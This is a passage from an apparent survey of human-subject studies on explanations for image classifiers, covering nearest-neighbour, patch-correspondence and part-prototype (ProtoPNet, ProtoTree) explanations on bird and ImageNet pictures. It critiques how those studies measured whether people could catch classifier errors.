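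The mix of right and wrong labels can reverse the ranking. If people kept the same acceptance rates on ordinary CUB pictures, where most labels are right, the nearest-neighbour group would decide correctly about 87.1% of the time, the group with no explanation 83.0% and the CHM-Corr group 80.5%. Only the nearest-neighbour group would do better than someone who accepted every label from the same classifier. People might become less suspicious once they noticed how often the model was right, but CHM-Corr's lead in the experiment depends on wrong labels being common.

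### The reversal on ImageNet

On ImageNet, accuracy was highest for people who saw no explanation (81.56%) and lowest for people who saw nearest neighbours (75.76%). The difference is more than four times its standard error. In the 2021 study, by contrast, nearest neighbours had raised accuracy on ImageNet.

In the 2021 study, every group judged labels from the same network. In the 2022 study, the group without explanations judged ResNet-50's labels, while the nearest-neighbour group judged another classifier's labels on a different sample of pictures. Nguyen and colleagues found that the group without explanations was much better at spotting classifier mistakes than the other groups. But ResNet-50's mistakes may have been easier to recognise, so the result doesn't show that explanations do harm on ImageNet.

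The confidence scores may also have mattered. ResNet-50's score is a probability that can take any value, while the other classifiers' scores are shares of 20 votes. Labels with 60% confidence can be correct more often under one kind of score than the other.

The boxes had little effect on ImageNet. They raised accuracy by 1.15 points for EMD-Corr and lowered it by 0.33 points for CHM-Corr, and neither difference was statistically significant. Boxes may matter less when people already know the categories. With unfamiliar birds, people have to compare details, and the boxes mark which ones to compare.

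Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful in decision making only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification with any kind of explanation. A box around a bird's face shows the user what to check, but not whether a small difference between two faces separates two species or just two birds of the same species.

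### Dividing the work by confidence

Nguyen and colleagues also estimated how accurate decisions would be if the software accepted high-confidence labels and people judged only the rest. They compared this with the software working alone, accepting high-confidence labels and rejecting all the others. In both cases, accuracy is the share of labels correctly accepted or rejected, which is why the software alone scores 87.38% on CUB with ResNet-50 although ResNet-50 names only 85.83% of the birds correctly.

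| Classifier | ImageNet, team | ImageNet, software alone | Gain | CUB, team | CUB, software alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 88.63% | 86.11% | +2.52 | 87.45% | 87.38% | +0.07 |
| Nearest neighbours | 87.24% | 85.95% | +1.29 | 86.66% | 87.40% | −0.74 |
| EMD-Corr | 88.02% | 85.91% | +2.11 | 86.86% | 86.88% | −0.02 |
| CHM-Corr | 87.89% | 85.36% | +2.53 | 86.25% | 85.48% | +0.77 |

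Nguyen and colleagues conclude that people and AI can achieve complementary performance on both datasets. The evidence is reasonably good for ImageNet, where all four human-AI teams were more accurate than the AI alone by more than a percentage point. On CUB, the average gain was only 0.02 points. The gain with ResNet-50 was 0.07 points, or about four of the 5,794 test pictures, and the gain with CHM-Corr was about 45 pictures.

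The study also had no group that worked without a model. Its "human-only" accuracy comes from people who saw the model's confidence for every label they judged. Unaided lay people would almost certainly do worse than the team on CUB, since they could hardly name 200 bird species, but the experiment did not measure this.

Routing by confidence can account for most of the gains. On ImageNet, ResNet-50's team gained 2.52 points without explanations, almost the same as CHM-Corr's team and more than the other two. On CUB, CHM-Corr's team gained 0.70 points more than ResNet-50's, which may reflect some benefit from the boxes. But CHM-Corr started from a lower accuracy, and its team finished below ResNet-50 alone. ResNet-50 without explanations gave the most accurate decisions on both datasets.

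A little arithmetic shows why even a useful explanation adds so little here. If the team and the software use the same confidence threshold, they differ only on the pictures below it:

gain = s × (a − e)

Here s is the share of pictures that go to people, a is people's accuracy on those pictures, and e is the share of them that the classifier labelled wrongly. The software rejects all of these labels, so it is right on a share e of the pictures. Suppose people receive 20% of the pictures, and the classifier is wrong on 60% of these. People who judge 70% of them correctly raise overall accuracy by 2 points. If an explanation lifts their accuracy by four points, to 74%, the gain grows to 2.8 points, an increase of only 0.8 points for the team.

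The formula also explains why the nearest-neighbour team did worst on CUB. People are given the doubtful labels, many of which are wrong, and the nearest-neighbour group was the most inclined to accept labels. That inclination would help in ordinary use if people judged every label. Whether an explanation should make people more trusting or more sceptical therefore depends on which labels they judge.

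The team accuracy estimates are for an ordinary mix of pictures, but the participants judged a pool in which half the labels were wrong. Low-confidence labels are wrong more often in such a pool than in ordinary use. If the calculation uses people's accuracy on those trials, it overstates team accuracy for the groups that reject labels most readily, such as the CHM-Corr group. The published comparison also leaves out the two groups with hidden boxes, so it doesn't directly show how much the boxes add to team accuracy.

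Research on other tasks also suggests that it matters who decides which cases go to people and which go to the AI. In the classification experiments that Fügener, Grahl and colleagues report in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, people and AI together could outperform an AI that was better than the people, but only when the AI passed work to the people, not when the people passed work to the AI.

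*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a meta-analysis of 370 results, found that people and AI together did on average 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. They did 0.54 worse when the AI was the better of the two, but 0.46 better when the person was. Routing by confidence can exploit this by giving people the pictures on which the model is weakest, where the person may be better even if the model is better overall. Such an advantage for people is plausible with the everyday objects in ImageNet, but much less so with similar birds.

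### Letting users choose the patches

The boxes show users which patches the classifier compared, but users can't change the selection. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look…*, Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) built and tested CHM-Corr++, a version of CHM-Corr that lets users select squares on the 7 by 7 grid. The classifier then compares only the selected patches and shows a new label with new training images and boxes. Users can repeat this as often as they like.

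In one example, CHM-Corr labelled a cardinal "summer tanager" after comparing only patches of the bird's body. When the user added the beak, the label changed to "cardinal".

The experiment had 18 participants, mostly master's and doctoral students in machine learning. They judged CUB labels in sets of 20, and many completed several sets, for a total of 1,400 decisions. In 28 sets they saw CHM-Corr's ordinary explanation. In the other 42 they could also choose patches, which they did 1.93 times per picture on average. Half of the labels in the pool were wrong, as in 2022.

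| | Ordinary explanation | User chooses patches |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 85.21% | 86.79% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 60.13% | 59.39% |
| Overall accuracy | 72.68% | 73.57% |

Choosing patches made almost no difference (p = 0.749), but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect. The spread of the scores suggests that the effect could be anywhere from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 6, so the study could have failed to detect an improvement as large as the one the boxes brought in 2022. This range is probably too narrow, because the significance test appears to treat the 70 sets as independent, although they came from only 18 people.

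Nguyen and colleagues also broke down the decisions by what happened to the label after the user chose patches.

| Original label | Label after the user's choice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Unchanged | 90.80% |
| Right | Changed to a wrong one | 75.21% |
| Wrong | Unchanged | 52.55% |
| Wrong | Changed to another wrong one | 62.11% |
| Wrong | Changed to the right one | 65.43% |

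People took a stable label as a sign that it was right, which was sensible because wrong labels were less stable. Judging from the averages, users' choices of patches changed roughly a quarter of the right labels and probably more than half of the wrong ones. But the rule also misled people. When a wrong label stayed the same after they chose patches, they accepted it almost half the time. When their choice changed a right label, such as "rufous hummingbird" to "Anna's hummingbird", they had a reason to reject it. The benefits and harms of the rule roughly cancelled out.

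Participants still accepted the classifier's original, wrong label about a third of the time when they saw it switch to the right one. They rejected the original label only three percentage points more often than when the classifier switched to another wrong label. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing that the classifier was unsure, and less from recognising the right bird.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the result was disappointing because the birds in CUB are mostly large, centred and clearly visible, so the classifier usually uses the right part of the image without help. An earlier test in the 2022 study supports this. When CHM-Corr had to compare the patches at five body parts marked by bird experts (the beak, belly, tail, right wing and right foot), its accuracy on CUB fell from 83.27% to about 81.5%. Using 10 or 15 marked points did not restore the original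 accuracy, so patches that make sense to a person are not necessarily the most useful ones for the network.

The other reason is that users cannot correct some mistakes. Choosing patches only reorders the 50 training images on the shortlist, so users cannot get the right species if it is not among them. In one case, a user's choices changed the model's prediction for a chipping sparrow from "Baird's sparrow" to "clay-colored sparrow", then "vesper sparrow", then "savannah sparrow", all of them wrong.

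CHM-Corr++ let users change the classifier's label, which comes closer to letting people correct a classifier than the earlier experiments did. But participants could still only accept or reject the *original* label as their final answer. Someone who got the classifier to change its label from "summer tanager" to "cardinal" could only reject "summer tanager", and got the same credit as someone who rejected it on a hunch. If participants could submit the new label, the experiment would measure how many birds they name correctly and how often they replace a right name with a wrong one.

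## Judging predictions from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree explanations

The classifiers in the experiments so far chose new images or patches to explain each picture. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree instead use a fixed set of learned parts, and their designers had mostly relied on hand-picked examples to argue that people could understand the results. Kim and colleagues then tested both models with human participants, which they say was a first, using a framework called HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations).

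### Nineteen studies and two tasks

HIVE consists of 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in total. Two studies used ProtoPNet and three used ProtoTree. The other 14 used heatmaps from GradCAM or BagNet, a classifier that scores many small regions of a picture separately and adds up the scores for each class. The first version appeared in 2021, and the final version in 2022 added heatmap studies on CUB, so readers can compare all four methods on birds.

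Kim and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants had to have completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 98%. On average, they rated their experience with machine learning between "have heard about" it and "know the basics". Each study used ten sets of pictures, with five people per set, so a study had 50 people and covered at most 100 pictures. Because five people judged each picture, the usual margins of error are probably somewhat too narrow.

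HIVE used both the accept-or-reject task and the four-option task. In the accept-or-reject task, each person judged ten predictions, five correct and five incorrect, on a four-point scale from confident that the prediction was incorrect to confident that it was correct. The upper two points count as acceptance.

On CUB, a number such as "Species 90" replaced the species name, so participants could not use what they already knew about catbirds or cardinals. Someone who sees only a photograph and a number would have to guess, so chance accuracy is a fair substitute for the accuracy of a group without explanations.

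### What was on the screen

Kim and colleagues cut both explanations down considerably. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the photograph and a list of pairs, each with a region of the photograph and the prototype that matched it. The prototype came with its source photograph, so people also saw whole birds of the species in question. The screen left out the heatmaps, the similarity scores, the weights and the total for the species. According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the pairs also appeared in random order, whereas ProtoPNet's own display starts with the most similar pair. (The screen for the accept-or-reject task in the 2021 version still told participants that the pairs ran from high to low similarity.)

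Before judging a prediction, participants rated how similar the two halves of each pair looked, from 1 to 4. This made them look at every part of the explanation, and meant they didn't need to see the model's scores, which would have influenced their ratings. The model had 1,669 prototypes left after pruning, or about eight per species. Each person therefore made roughly 80 ratings in the accept-or-reject task and more than 130 in the four-option task, although the four-option task had only four photographs.

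Participants in the four-option study took 10.9 minutes on average, which leaves less than five seconds per pair even if they skipped the instructions.

A ProtoTree path has fewer parts, but pilot users found the whole tree overwhelming. Participants in the accept-or-reject task therefore saw only the path that the photograph took, from top to bottom. In the four-option task, participants saw all of the model's decisions except the last two. They made those two themselves, judging each time whether the prototype was present in the photograph, and their answers led to one of four species.

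### Accepting and rejecting single predictions

The table shows the results of the accept-or-reject task on CUB. In two of the heatmap studies, participants also saw three example images from the predicted species.

| Explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | Youden's index | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 | 59.8% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 | 51.6% |
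| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 | 52.6% |
| GradCAM and three images | 83.2% | 63.2% | 20.0 | 60.0% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 | 59.0% |
| BagNet and three images | 83.6% | 55.6% | 28.0 | 64.0% |

ProtoPNet's users could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some degree, clearly better than chance, but they still accepted more than half of the wrong ones. ProtoTree's users accepted right and wrong predictions at almost the same rate, and their index of 3.2 is smaller than its standard error of about 4.

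ProtoPNet also scores well above GradCAM when participants see no example images, but that comparison is unfair to GradCAM. A GradCAM heatmap marks part of the photograph without showing what "Species 90" looks like, so the task is close to impossible with the names hidden. ProtoPNet's explanation shows the species through the source photographs of its prototypes. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the studies with three example images, which allows a fairer comparison. Compared with those results, ProtoPNet did about as well as GradCAM and perhaps worse than BagNet, though the eight-point gap to BagNet is only slightly larger than its standard error.

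This is the closest HIVE comes to comparing learned parts with whole training images. About eight matched parts from a species helped people about as much as three ordinary photographs of it with a heatmap. Most of the benefit of ProtoPNet's explanation may have come from the source photographs, with the matching adding little. Showing another group the source photographs without the marked regions would have settled this, much as hiding the boxes did for patch correspondences.

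The same reasoning may explain part of ProtoTree's poor result. Species share a tree's prototypes, and the absence of a prototype counts as evidence, so an explanation can consist mostly of image patches from other species. The user may never see the predicted species clearly.

In ordinary use, where most predictions are right, even ProtoPNet's users would do worse than someone who accepted every prediction. The model labels 79.9% of CUB test pictures correctly, so a person who accepted everything would be right that often. At the acceptance rates in the table, ProtoPNet's users would decide correctly on about 68% of the pictures, 12 points fewer.

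Kim and colleagues conclude more broadly from these figures that explanations lead people to trust predictions whether or not they are correct, which they call confirmation bias. Every group in the table did accept more than half of the wrong predictions, but ProtoPNet users leaned only slightly towards acceptance. In the 2021 version, their average confidence in wrong predictions was 2.4 on the four-point scale, just below the neutral 2.5.

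HIVE can't show whether the explanations caused people to lean towards accepting predictions. It had no group that saw no explanations, so it can't separate trust in explanations from trust in computers. Chance is a good baseline for accuracy but not for willingness to accept, because people may accept a computer's answers just because they expect it to be right most of the time. In the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, people who saw no explanation accepted 58.78% of the wrong labels on CUB. The studies with example images are slight evidence against explanations causing the lean, since the three images made people accept more right predictions on CUB and slightly fewer wrong ones.

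### Finding the wrong turn in a tree

The accept-or-reject task may have been unfair to ProtoTree because it ignored the model's structure. Participants rated each pair of patches separately, as with ProtoPNet, but ProtoTree makes a series of decisions in which one mistake invalidates every later step. Kim and colleagues therefore ran another study with 50 people, who followed the model's decision path and marked the first step at which they disagreed, or chose "Agree with All". Participants then said how confident they were in the prediction.

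Their accuracy was 52.8%, compared with the 53.6% that the 2021 version reports for the original study. That figure is two points above the one implied by the acceptance rates in the table, probably because it was scored differently. Neither result differs reliably from 50%. With 50 people, the margin of error is about five or six points, so a large benefit is very unlikely, but a small one could have gone undetected.

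Participants seem to have understood decision trees. To check this, Kim and colleagues had introduced them with a toy model that sorts photographs of fruit by colour, count and shape. For example, it judges a fruit to be yellow, then skinny, and classifies it as "Fruit E". After a worked example, participants judged in two exercises whether the toy model was right or wrong, and 86.5% of their answers were correct.

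This rules out the simplest explanation, that participants couldn't follow a branching series of decisions or didn't understand that one bad step leads to a wrong answer. It also makes general carelessness less likely. But the fruit tree differs from ProtoTree in that its questions name features, such as "yellow", while a ProtoTree node shows an unnamed patch that users must interpret. The fruit tree is also much shorter, with only three decision nodes.

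The length of a ProtoTree explanation can by itself make a prediction harder to judge. Suppose a user agrees with the model on 95% of steps when every step is correct. Over an average path of 8.3 steps, that user will disagree with at least one step in about 35% of correct explanations. When the tree has made a mistake, the user has to find one bad step among eight or nine, and the rest may look sensible.

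The example screen for this study, printed in the 2021 version, illustrates the difficulty of the task. It shows a path with nine steps. The model classified the prototype as absent at eight of them, with similarities between 0.00 and 0.11, and as present at one, with a similarity of 1.00. To accept the prediction, a user has to agree eight times that a small part of another photograph does not appear in this one. This study showed users the similarity scores, unlike the other prototype studies, but they still did no better than chance.

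So the difficulty probably comes from the individual patches or the number of steps. HIVE does not show which, because no study gave people a short tree with ProtoTree's patches or a long tree with nameable features.

### Choosing among four species

In the four-option task, where guessing gives 25%, people scored 54.5% with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, both reliably above chance. With GradCAM on CUB, people picked the right species 71.2% of the time when the model's prediction was right.

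GradCAM's users judged ten pictures, five that the model had labelled correctly and five that it had not. For the misclassified pictures, they saw heatmaps for the model's top three classes and for the true one. ProtoPNet's users saw four pictures and ProtoTree's users saw ten, all of which the model had labelled correctly. According to the supplement, the ProtoPNet study was limited in this way because the explanations were too complex for a longer study. Even with fewer pictures, the ProtoPNet studies took twice as long as those with heatmaps. Misclassified pictures also pose a structural problem for ProtoTree, because when the tree makes a mistake higher up, the true species may not be among the four that the last two decisions can reach.

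This limits what we can conclude from the 54.5%. Since the model was right every time, the true species was always the one whose prototypes the model had matched best. A participant who picked the most convincing set of matches was following the model, and would have picked the wrong bird on a picture that the model got wrong. In the 2021 version's ImageNet studies with hidden names, the model had mislabelled half of the pictures. With BagNet's heatmaps, people identified the model's output 56.0% of the time but the true class only 42.0% of the time. ProtoPNet's score would very likely have been lower with such pictures included.

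The task therefore measures whether people can see why the model preferred the right species to three others. HIVE's only evidence on whether people can catch either prototype model's errors comes from the accept-or-reject task.

GradCAM's 17-point lead over ProtoPNet also doesn't show that heatmaps explain bird classifications better than prototypes do. Kim and colleagues scaled the four heatmaps for each picture together, to preserve the differences in intensity between them. A class that the network strongly favours tends to get a stronger heatmap, so participants could do well by choosing the brightest of the four, without asking whether the marked region made sense. Participants who saw ProtoPNet's explanations had no comparable clue, because they saw them without the scores and weights.

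ProtoTree's 33.8% is hard to compare with either figure, because its users made two decisions about single patches instead of comparing four explanations. If both decisions have to be right and people do equally well on each, 33.8% overall means that about 58% of the individual decisions were right (0.58 × 0.58 is about 0.34), compared with 50% for guessing. This measures more directly than the accept-or-reject task whether people's judgments match a ProtoTree node's output, and they match only slightly more often than chance. At that rate of agreement, people could not reliably check a path of eight steps.

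### Objections to HIVE's design

Davoodi and colleagues consider HIVE a flawed test of prototype models and designed their own experiments. Some of their objections are stronger than others, and they do not all apply to the same results.

They first object that people differ in what they mean by "somewhat similar", which makes ratings on a fine scale unreliable. Kim and colleagues had already simplified the ratings because people in early trials found it too hard to give a precise similarity score. More importantly, the two main results hardly depend on the scale, since participants make one choice in the four-option task and only the side of the midpoint counts in the accept-or-reject task. The objection does apply to HIVE's comparison of human and model similarity, which found almost no relation between the two. For the task results, fatigue from giving the ratings may have been a bigger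 problem than their unreliability.

Davoodi and colleagues also object that HIVE sorts the prototypes by class before showing them, which they describe as the opposite of how many part-prototype models work. This objection seems wrong for ProtoPNet, because a species' total score comes almost entirely from its own prototypes, so grouping them by species matches the calculation quite closely. The objection would be stronger for models in which species share prototypes, but the only such model in HIVE is ProtoTree, and its screen followed the path through the tree.

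Hiding the activation values is a more serious problem. ProtoPNet's scores rise so steeply for close matches that one match at a squared distance of 0.01 contributes as much as about 20 matches at a squared distance of 4. A participant who sees eight pairs in random order, without scores, can't know that one of them almost determined the prediction. HIVE therefore tested a reduced version of ProtoPNet's explanation, and the full one might do better or worse.

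But putting the scores back would have spoiled the four-option task. The model was right every time, so participants could have been too, just by adding up the scores and picking the highest total. In the accept-or-reject task, the scores would reveal less about the right answer, and a low total might warn people of a mistake, as a low confidence score does. Leaving them out probably did the most harm there. HIVE's only evidence on this is the follow-up with ProtoTree, where the scores were visible and didn't help. But nearly all of those scores were close to 0 or 1, so they added little to the words "absent" and "present".

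Davoodi and colleagues also point out that HIVE scored people by species although nothing suggests that they knew the fine distinctions between 200 kinds of birds. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose birds and hid the names so that people would have to rely on the explanation. Still, a low score may mean that the explanation is poor, or that it points to the right detail but the detail is too subtle for a layperson. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were neither machine learning practitioners nor bird experts, and they ask how experts would judge the same explanations, which HIVE did not test.

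The last objection is that the rectangles around image parts are misleading. HIVE used rectangles because both models came with them, and it removed the heatmaps that might have corrected the impression. Kim and colleagues do not answer this objection in their account. The low scores may therefore partly reflect a bad way of drawing prototypes, which a designer could fix without changing the model. Nobody has tested this by repeating HIVE's tasks with outlines instead of rectangles.

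The two teams disagree less about ProtoTree than one might expect. Davoodi and colleagues left it out of their test of the decision process, partly because they consider HIVE's two tasks adequate for a tree. They add that Kim and colleagues found the tree structure interpretable, but that is true only of the fruit tree. With ProtoTree, HIVE's participants performed at chance in both versions of the accept-or-reject task. If the tasks are adequate, as Davoodi and colleagues accept, this result counts against the model.

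ProtoTree's failure is HIVE's best-supported finding. It appeared in two separate groups of 50 people, with and without the tree structure, and with and without visible scores. The evidence that ProtoPNet's users miss about half of its mistakes is also solid, but only for the stripped display. The rankings of the four methods are the least reliable result, because Kim and colleagues had to simplify each explanation differently, and the simplifications changed how hard the tasks were. They also name the small samples as a limit, and this matters most for the rankings. Fifty people are enough to tell 54.5% from 25%, but not to separate two methods a few points apart.

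### Later studies that borrow the tasks

Kim and colleagues released their code so that others could test new methods in the same way. They also warned that researchers might design experiments that favour their own method, even unintentionally. Most later studies with part-prototypes were run by people introducing a new model.

*This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) is the closest to a replication, and two of ProtoPNet's designers worked on it. Its model, ProtoConcepts, replaces each prototype with a small ball in feature space. The user sees several training patches that fall inside the ball and can look for what they have in common. If all the patches show a grey head but only some show a red throat, the ball probably doesn't represent the throat.

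The study used ten pictures from CUB. For each one, participants saw explanations for the model's two most probable species, without the probabilities, and said which species the model had predicted. There were 49 usable responses for each model. Participants were right 62.1% of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5% with ProtoPNet, compared with 50% for guessing. The ProtoPNet result does not differ reliably from chance (p = 0.288).

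People may be able to rule out the less similar species but not tell the top two apart. That would reconcile this result with HIVE, where ProtoPNet's users scored more than twice what guessing would give. Someone who always eliminated the third and fourth candidates and then guessed between the other two would score 50% in HIVE's task, and the actual 54.5% is only about one standard error higher. This explanation remains a guess, because HIVE's published averages don't show which wrong species people chose. It matters for checking predictions because when a fine-grained classifier is wrong, it has usually confused close candidates.

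In *LucidPPN*, Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024) compared two newer models, PIP-Net and LucidPPN, with 30 people each and ten questions per person. Both models represent each prototype by ten patches, but LucidPPN handles colour separately, so the user can see whether a match rests on colour or on shape and texture. Participants again guessed which of its top two species the model had chosen, without seeing the scores. They were right 60.0% of the time with PIP-Net and 67.9% with LucidPPN.

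The difference is just significant (p = 0.044), and only because the test was one-sided, meaning that it looked only for an advantage for LucidPPN. LucidPPN's screen also had a drawing of a bird that showed where each part belongs, so colour may not explain the whole difference. Like HIVE, the study used only correctly labelled pictures, in this case those that both models had labelled correctly.

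These two studies suggest that explanations are easier to read when they show several patches per prototype and say what kind of match each prototype represents. Neither study can show that people get better at rejecting wrong predictions, because participants were asked only what the model had predicted. Scores of 60 to 68% are also still modest for a question with two options.

*EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that adds prototypes to an already trained network without changing its predictions. Its tables of user results list ProtoPNet at 0.732 ± 0.249 and 0.515 ± 0.052. These exactly match the figures from HIVE and from Ma and colleagues, so they appear to be copied from there rather than measured in a new experiment. The 0.732 is the share of *right* predictions that people accepted, so someone who accepted every prediction would score 1. The ± 0.249 is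 the spread between individual participants, while the ± 0.052 must be a margin of error for the average, despite its label in the original, because individual scores on ten questions vary far more than that.

Other teams have taken HIVE further from its original purpose. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) used the four-option task for a model that bases its predictions on groups of image features. As in the original experiments, the error bars were too wide to show which method was best. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) had 120 people pick which of four image regions matched a learned part. This tests whether a part has a recognisable meaning, and participants do not judge a prediction. *Tell me why* (2025) says HIVE does not apply to its own study of whether the images behind a prototype share a concept, but names it as one component that a clinical evaluation would need.

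None of these studies put ProtoTree in front of new participants, and none repeated the accept-or-reject task with ProtoPNet's scores restored.

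## Do people and models agree on what looks similar?

A part-prototype explanation gives people little help in judging the label if they don't see a likeness between the matched regions. That could explain the low scores in HIVE, and several teams have investigated this possibility by asking people about the likeness.

### Human ratings and model scores

HIVE's participants rated how similar each pair of regions looked, and Kim and colleagues compared these ratings with the models' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was 0.06, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no linear relation. ProtoTree's scores mostly lie close to 0 or 1, so the low correlation largely means that people rated regions the model scored as present hardly any higher than regions it scored as absent.

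ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable from one picture to the next, so Kim and colleagues used a rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the scores. The correlation was −0.25 in the four-option task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the accept-or-reject task (p = 0.12). They report no significant negative correlation and conclude that people and the model judge similarity differently.

This wording implies that agreement would produce a negative number, probably because rank 1 is the model's best match. If people agreed with the model, low ranks would then go with high human ratings, and perfect agreement would be −1. Both results are negative, so they suggest some agreement.

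The ProtoPNet test was also too small to establish a gap. Both p-values are consistent with a test on ten data points, perhaps one average rating for each of the ten ranks. With ten points, a rank correlation must reach about ±0.65 to be significant. If the true correlation were −0.5, which would be fairly strong agreement, a test of that size would fail to detect it about 70% of the time. HIVE therefore suggests a gap for ProtoTree but doesn't show whether there is one for ProtoPNet.

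### Clear prototypes, poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues tested more models and asked people separately whether a prototype marks something meaningful and whether the region it matches in a new picture shows the same thing. To answer, people need to know what a bird or a car is, but they don't need to tell bird species or car models apart.

The team trained seven methods on CUB, on photographs of 196 car models, and on seven ImageNet categories of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves. Four build on ProtoPNet. Deformable ProtoPNet lets the pieces of a prototype shift position, and SPARROW favours narrow and distinct prototypes. TesNet keeps the prototypes of a class at right angles to one another in feature space, and ProtoPool shares prototypes among classes. The other three are ProtoPNet itself, ProtoTree and a baseline, ACE, which is not a classifier. ACE cuts training images into segments and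 groups those that a network represents similarly.

Workers on Mechanical Turk had to answer all seven questions of a qualification test correctly before they could take part. The main questions came in sets of ten, including two with known answers to exclude careless workers.

In the first experiment, workers saw two prototypes from different methods and picked the better one. They were asked to imagine someone pointing to the marked region and saying that this part makes the picture a bird, a car or a lion. In one version they had to pick one of the two, so the results only rank the methods. Another version also let them answer "Both" or "None", which gives a rough estimate of the share of prototypes they found acceptable.

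The second experiment had the same two versions, but each option was a prototype and the region it matched in a new picture. Davoodi and colleagues used the prototypes that mattered most for the classification, so these should be among each model's better matches.

| Method | Prototype preferred (forced choice) | Prototype acceptable | Match preferred (forced choice) | Match similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
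| ProtoPNet | 51.65% | 65.50% | 64.47% | 40.41% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 38.04% | 60.26% | 46.12% | 35.03% |
| SPARROW | 38.69% | 51.79% | 43.89% | 36.74% |
| ProtoTree | 63.64% | 89.56% | 51.93% | 34.97% |
| TesNet | 73.26% | 95.18% | 71.88% | 42.98% |
| ProtoPool | 47.41% | 61.11% | 48.25% | 31.71% |
| ACE | 37.64% | 53.25% | 22.63% | 30.56% |

People accepted about two thirds of the prototypes but only a little over a third of the matches. The averages imply that they answered "Both" much more often than "None" for prototypes, but that "None" led "Both" by nearly 30 percentage points for matches.

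The contrast is greatest for ProtoTree, whose prototypes ranked second and whose matches ranked fifth. A neatly outlined bird's head is a clear prototype regardless of what the model later matches it to. The prototype has to look sensible in only one training image, but the model has to find a sensible match for it in every new image. Showing attractive prototypes therefore establishes very little about a model's explanations. Of ProtoPNet's four descendants, only TesNet produced matches that people preferred to ProtoPNet's.

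The percentages depend partly on the comparison, because workers always judged two items side by side and an adequate match could lose to a better one. There were also no randomly paired regions to show how often people call *any* two bird parts similar. ACE is the closest to such a baseline, and ProtoTree's matches scored only four percentage points higher. Each percentage for matches has a standard error of at least two points, so ProtoPNet's lead over ProtoTree could be due to chance, but TesNet's lead over ProtoPool is too large to be explained that way.

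The choice of matches is also a problem for ProtoTree, because a tree can rely on the absence of a prototype. When a node counts a prototype as absent, the closest region should look different from it, so a worker who says they look different agrees with the model.

### Guessing the class from its prototypes

A prototype can be clear and still not help users tell which class it represents. *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann et al., 2022) tested this with a game of "Guess who?", in which 15 users matched sets of prototypes to ten ImageNet classes. Users were right 98% of the time with ProtoPNet's prototypes and 55% with ProtoTree's, compared with about 10% expected from guessing.

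The users then saw each prototype with its class and said whether it was useful for identifying that class. Only 27% of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20% of ProtoTree's counted as "totally useful". This seems to mean that every user found them useful, which would be a strict standard.

ProtoPNet's two figures are consistent because each class has ten prototypes, and one good prototype can be enough to identify the class. For the snowmobile, two prototypes showed the whole vehicle, three showed parts of the skis, and three showed background. Anyone who sees the whole vehicle will name the class, so the other eight prototypes could be useless without lowering the score. The 98% is therefore almost no evidence about whether the typical prototype is understandable. It is also little evidence about birds, because Sinhamahapatra and colleagues chose these classes so that users would not need expert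 knowledge.

ProtoTree did worse because its classes share prototypes, and the first prototypes on a path often come from something unrelated. For example, according to Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, the prototypes on the path to the snowmobile would suggest an aeroplane, except for the last one, which shows snow.

This is compatible with ProtoTree's score of 89.56% in the study by Davoodi and colleagues, because their workers judged whether a region identified the subject of its *own* picture. An aeroplane's tail easily identifies an aeroplane, but it doesn't help someone guess "snowmobile".

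### Close in feature space but not to the eye

Classifiers are not directly trained to match things that people find similar. Davoodi and colleagues point out that a model can classify a picture correctly as long as the picture is closer to a prototype of the right class than to those of other classes, even if it isn't close to any of them.

Suppose a ProtoPNet has one prototype per class, and a picture of a wolf lies at a squared distance of 9 from the wolf prototype and 12 from the fox prototype. The similarity scores are log(10/9), or 0.105, and log(13/12), or 0.080. Both are very low, but the wolf score is higher, so the model labels the picture correctly. The user then sees a region of the picture next to a wolf prototype that may not resemble it at all.

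Davoodi and colleagues found that a TesNet with only seven prototypes, one for each of the seven ImageNet categories, classified about 88% of the pictures correctly, although its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. Using fewer prototypes makes an explanation shorter, but each one then has to cover a whole category, so the matches may get worse, which accuracy doesn't measure.

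Sinhamahapatra and colleagues looked for similar failures in artificial pictures of simple shapes, where they knew which parts defined each class. In one set, each class had three shapes and shared some of them with other classes. All of ProtoPNet's prototypes for one class pointed to the background, yet the model was still highly accurate. In a simpler set, where no two classes shared a shape, ProtoTree matched a sphere to a prototype showing the edges of a cube. These errors cannot be due to subtle differences between species or to users' ignorance.

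They also tested whether small changes to a photograph affect the matches. When they cropped a picture of a western grebe to its head, two of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes came from other species. When they rotated the picture by 25 degrees, one of the top three was a piece of background from a photo of another species. A person would still see the same bird after either change. Training ProtoPNet with the more varied crops and distortions that ProtoTree uses did not help. ProtoTree's path stayed the same in these tests, so a model can be stable under such changes and still make matches that people find unconvincing.

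### Rectangles in the wrong place

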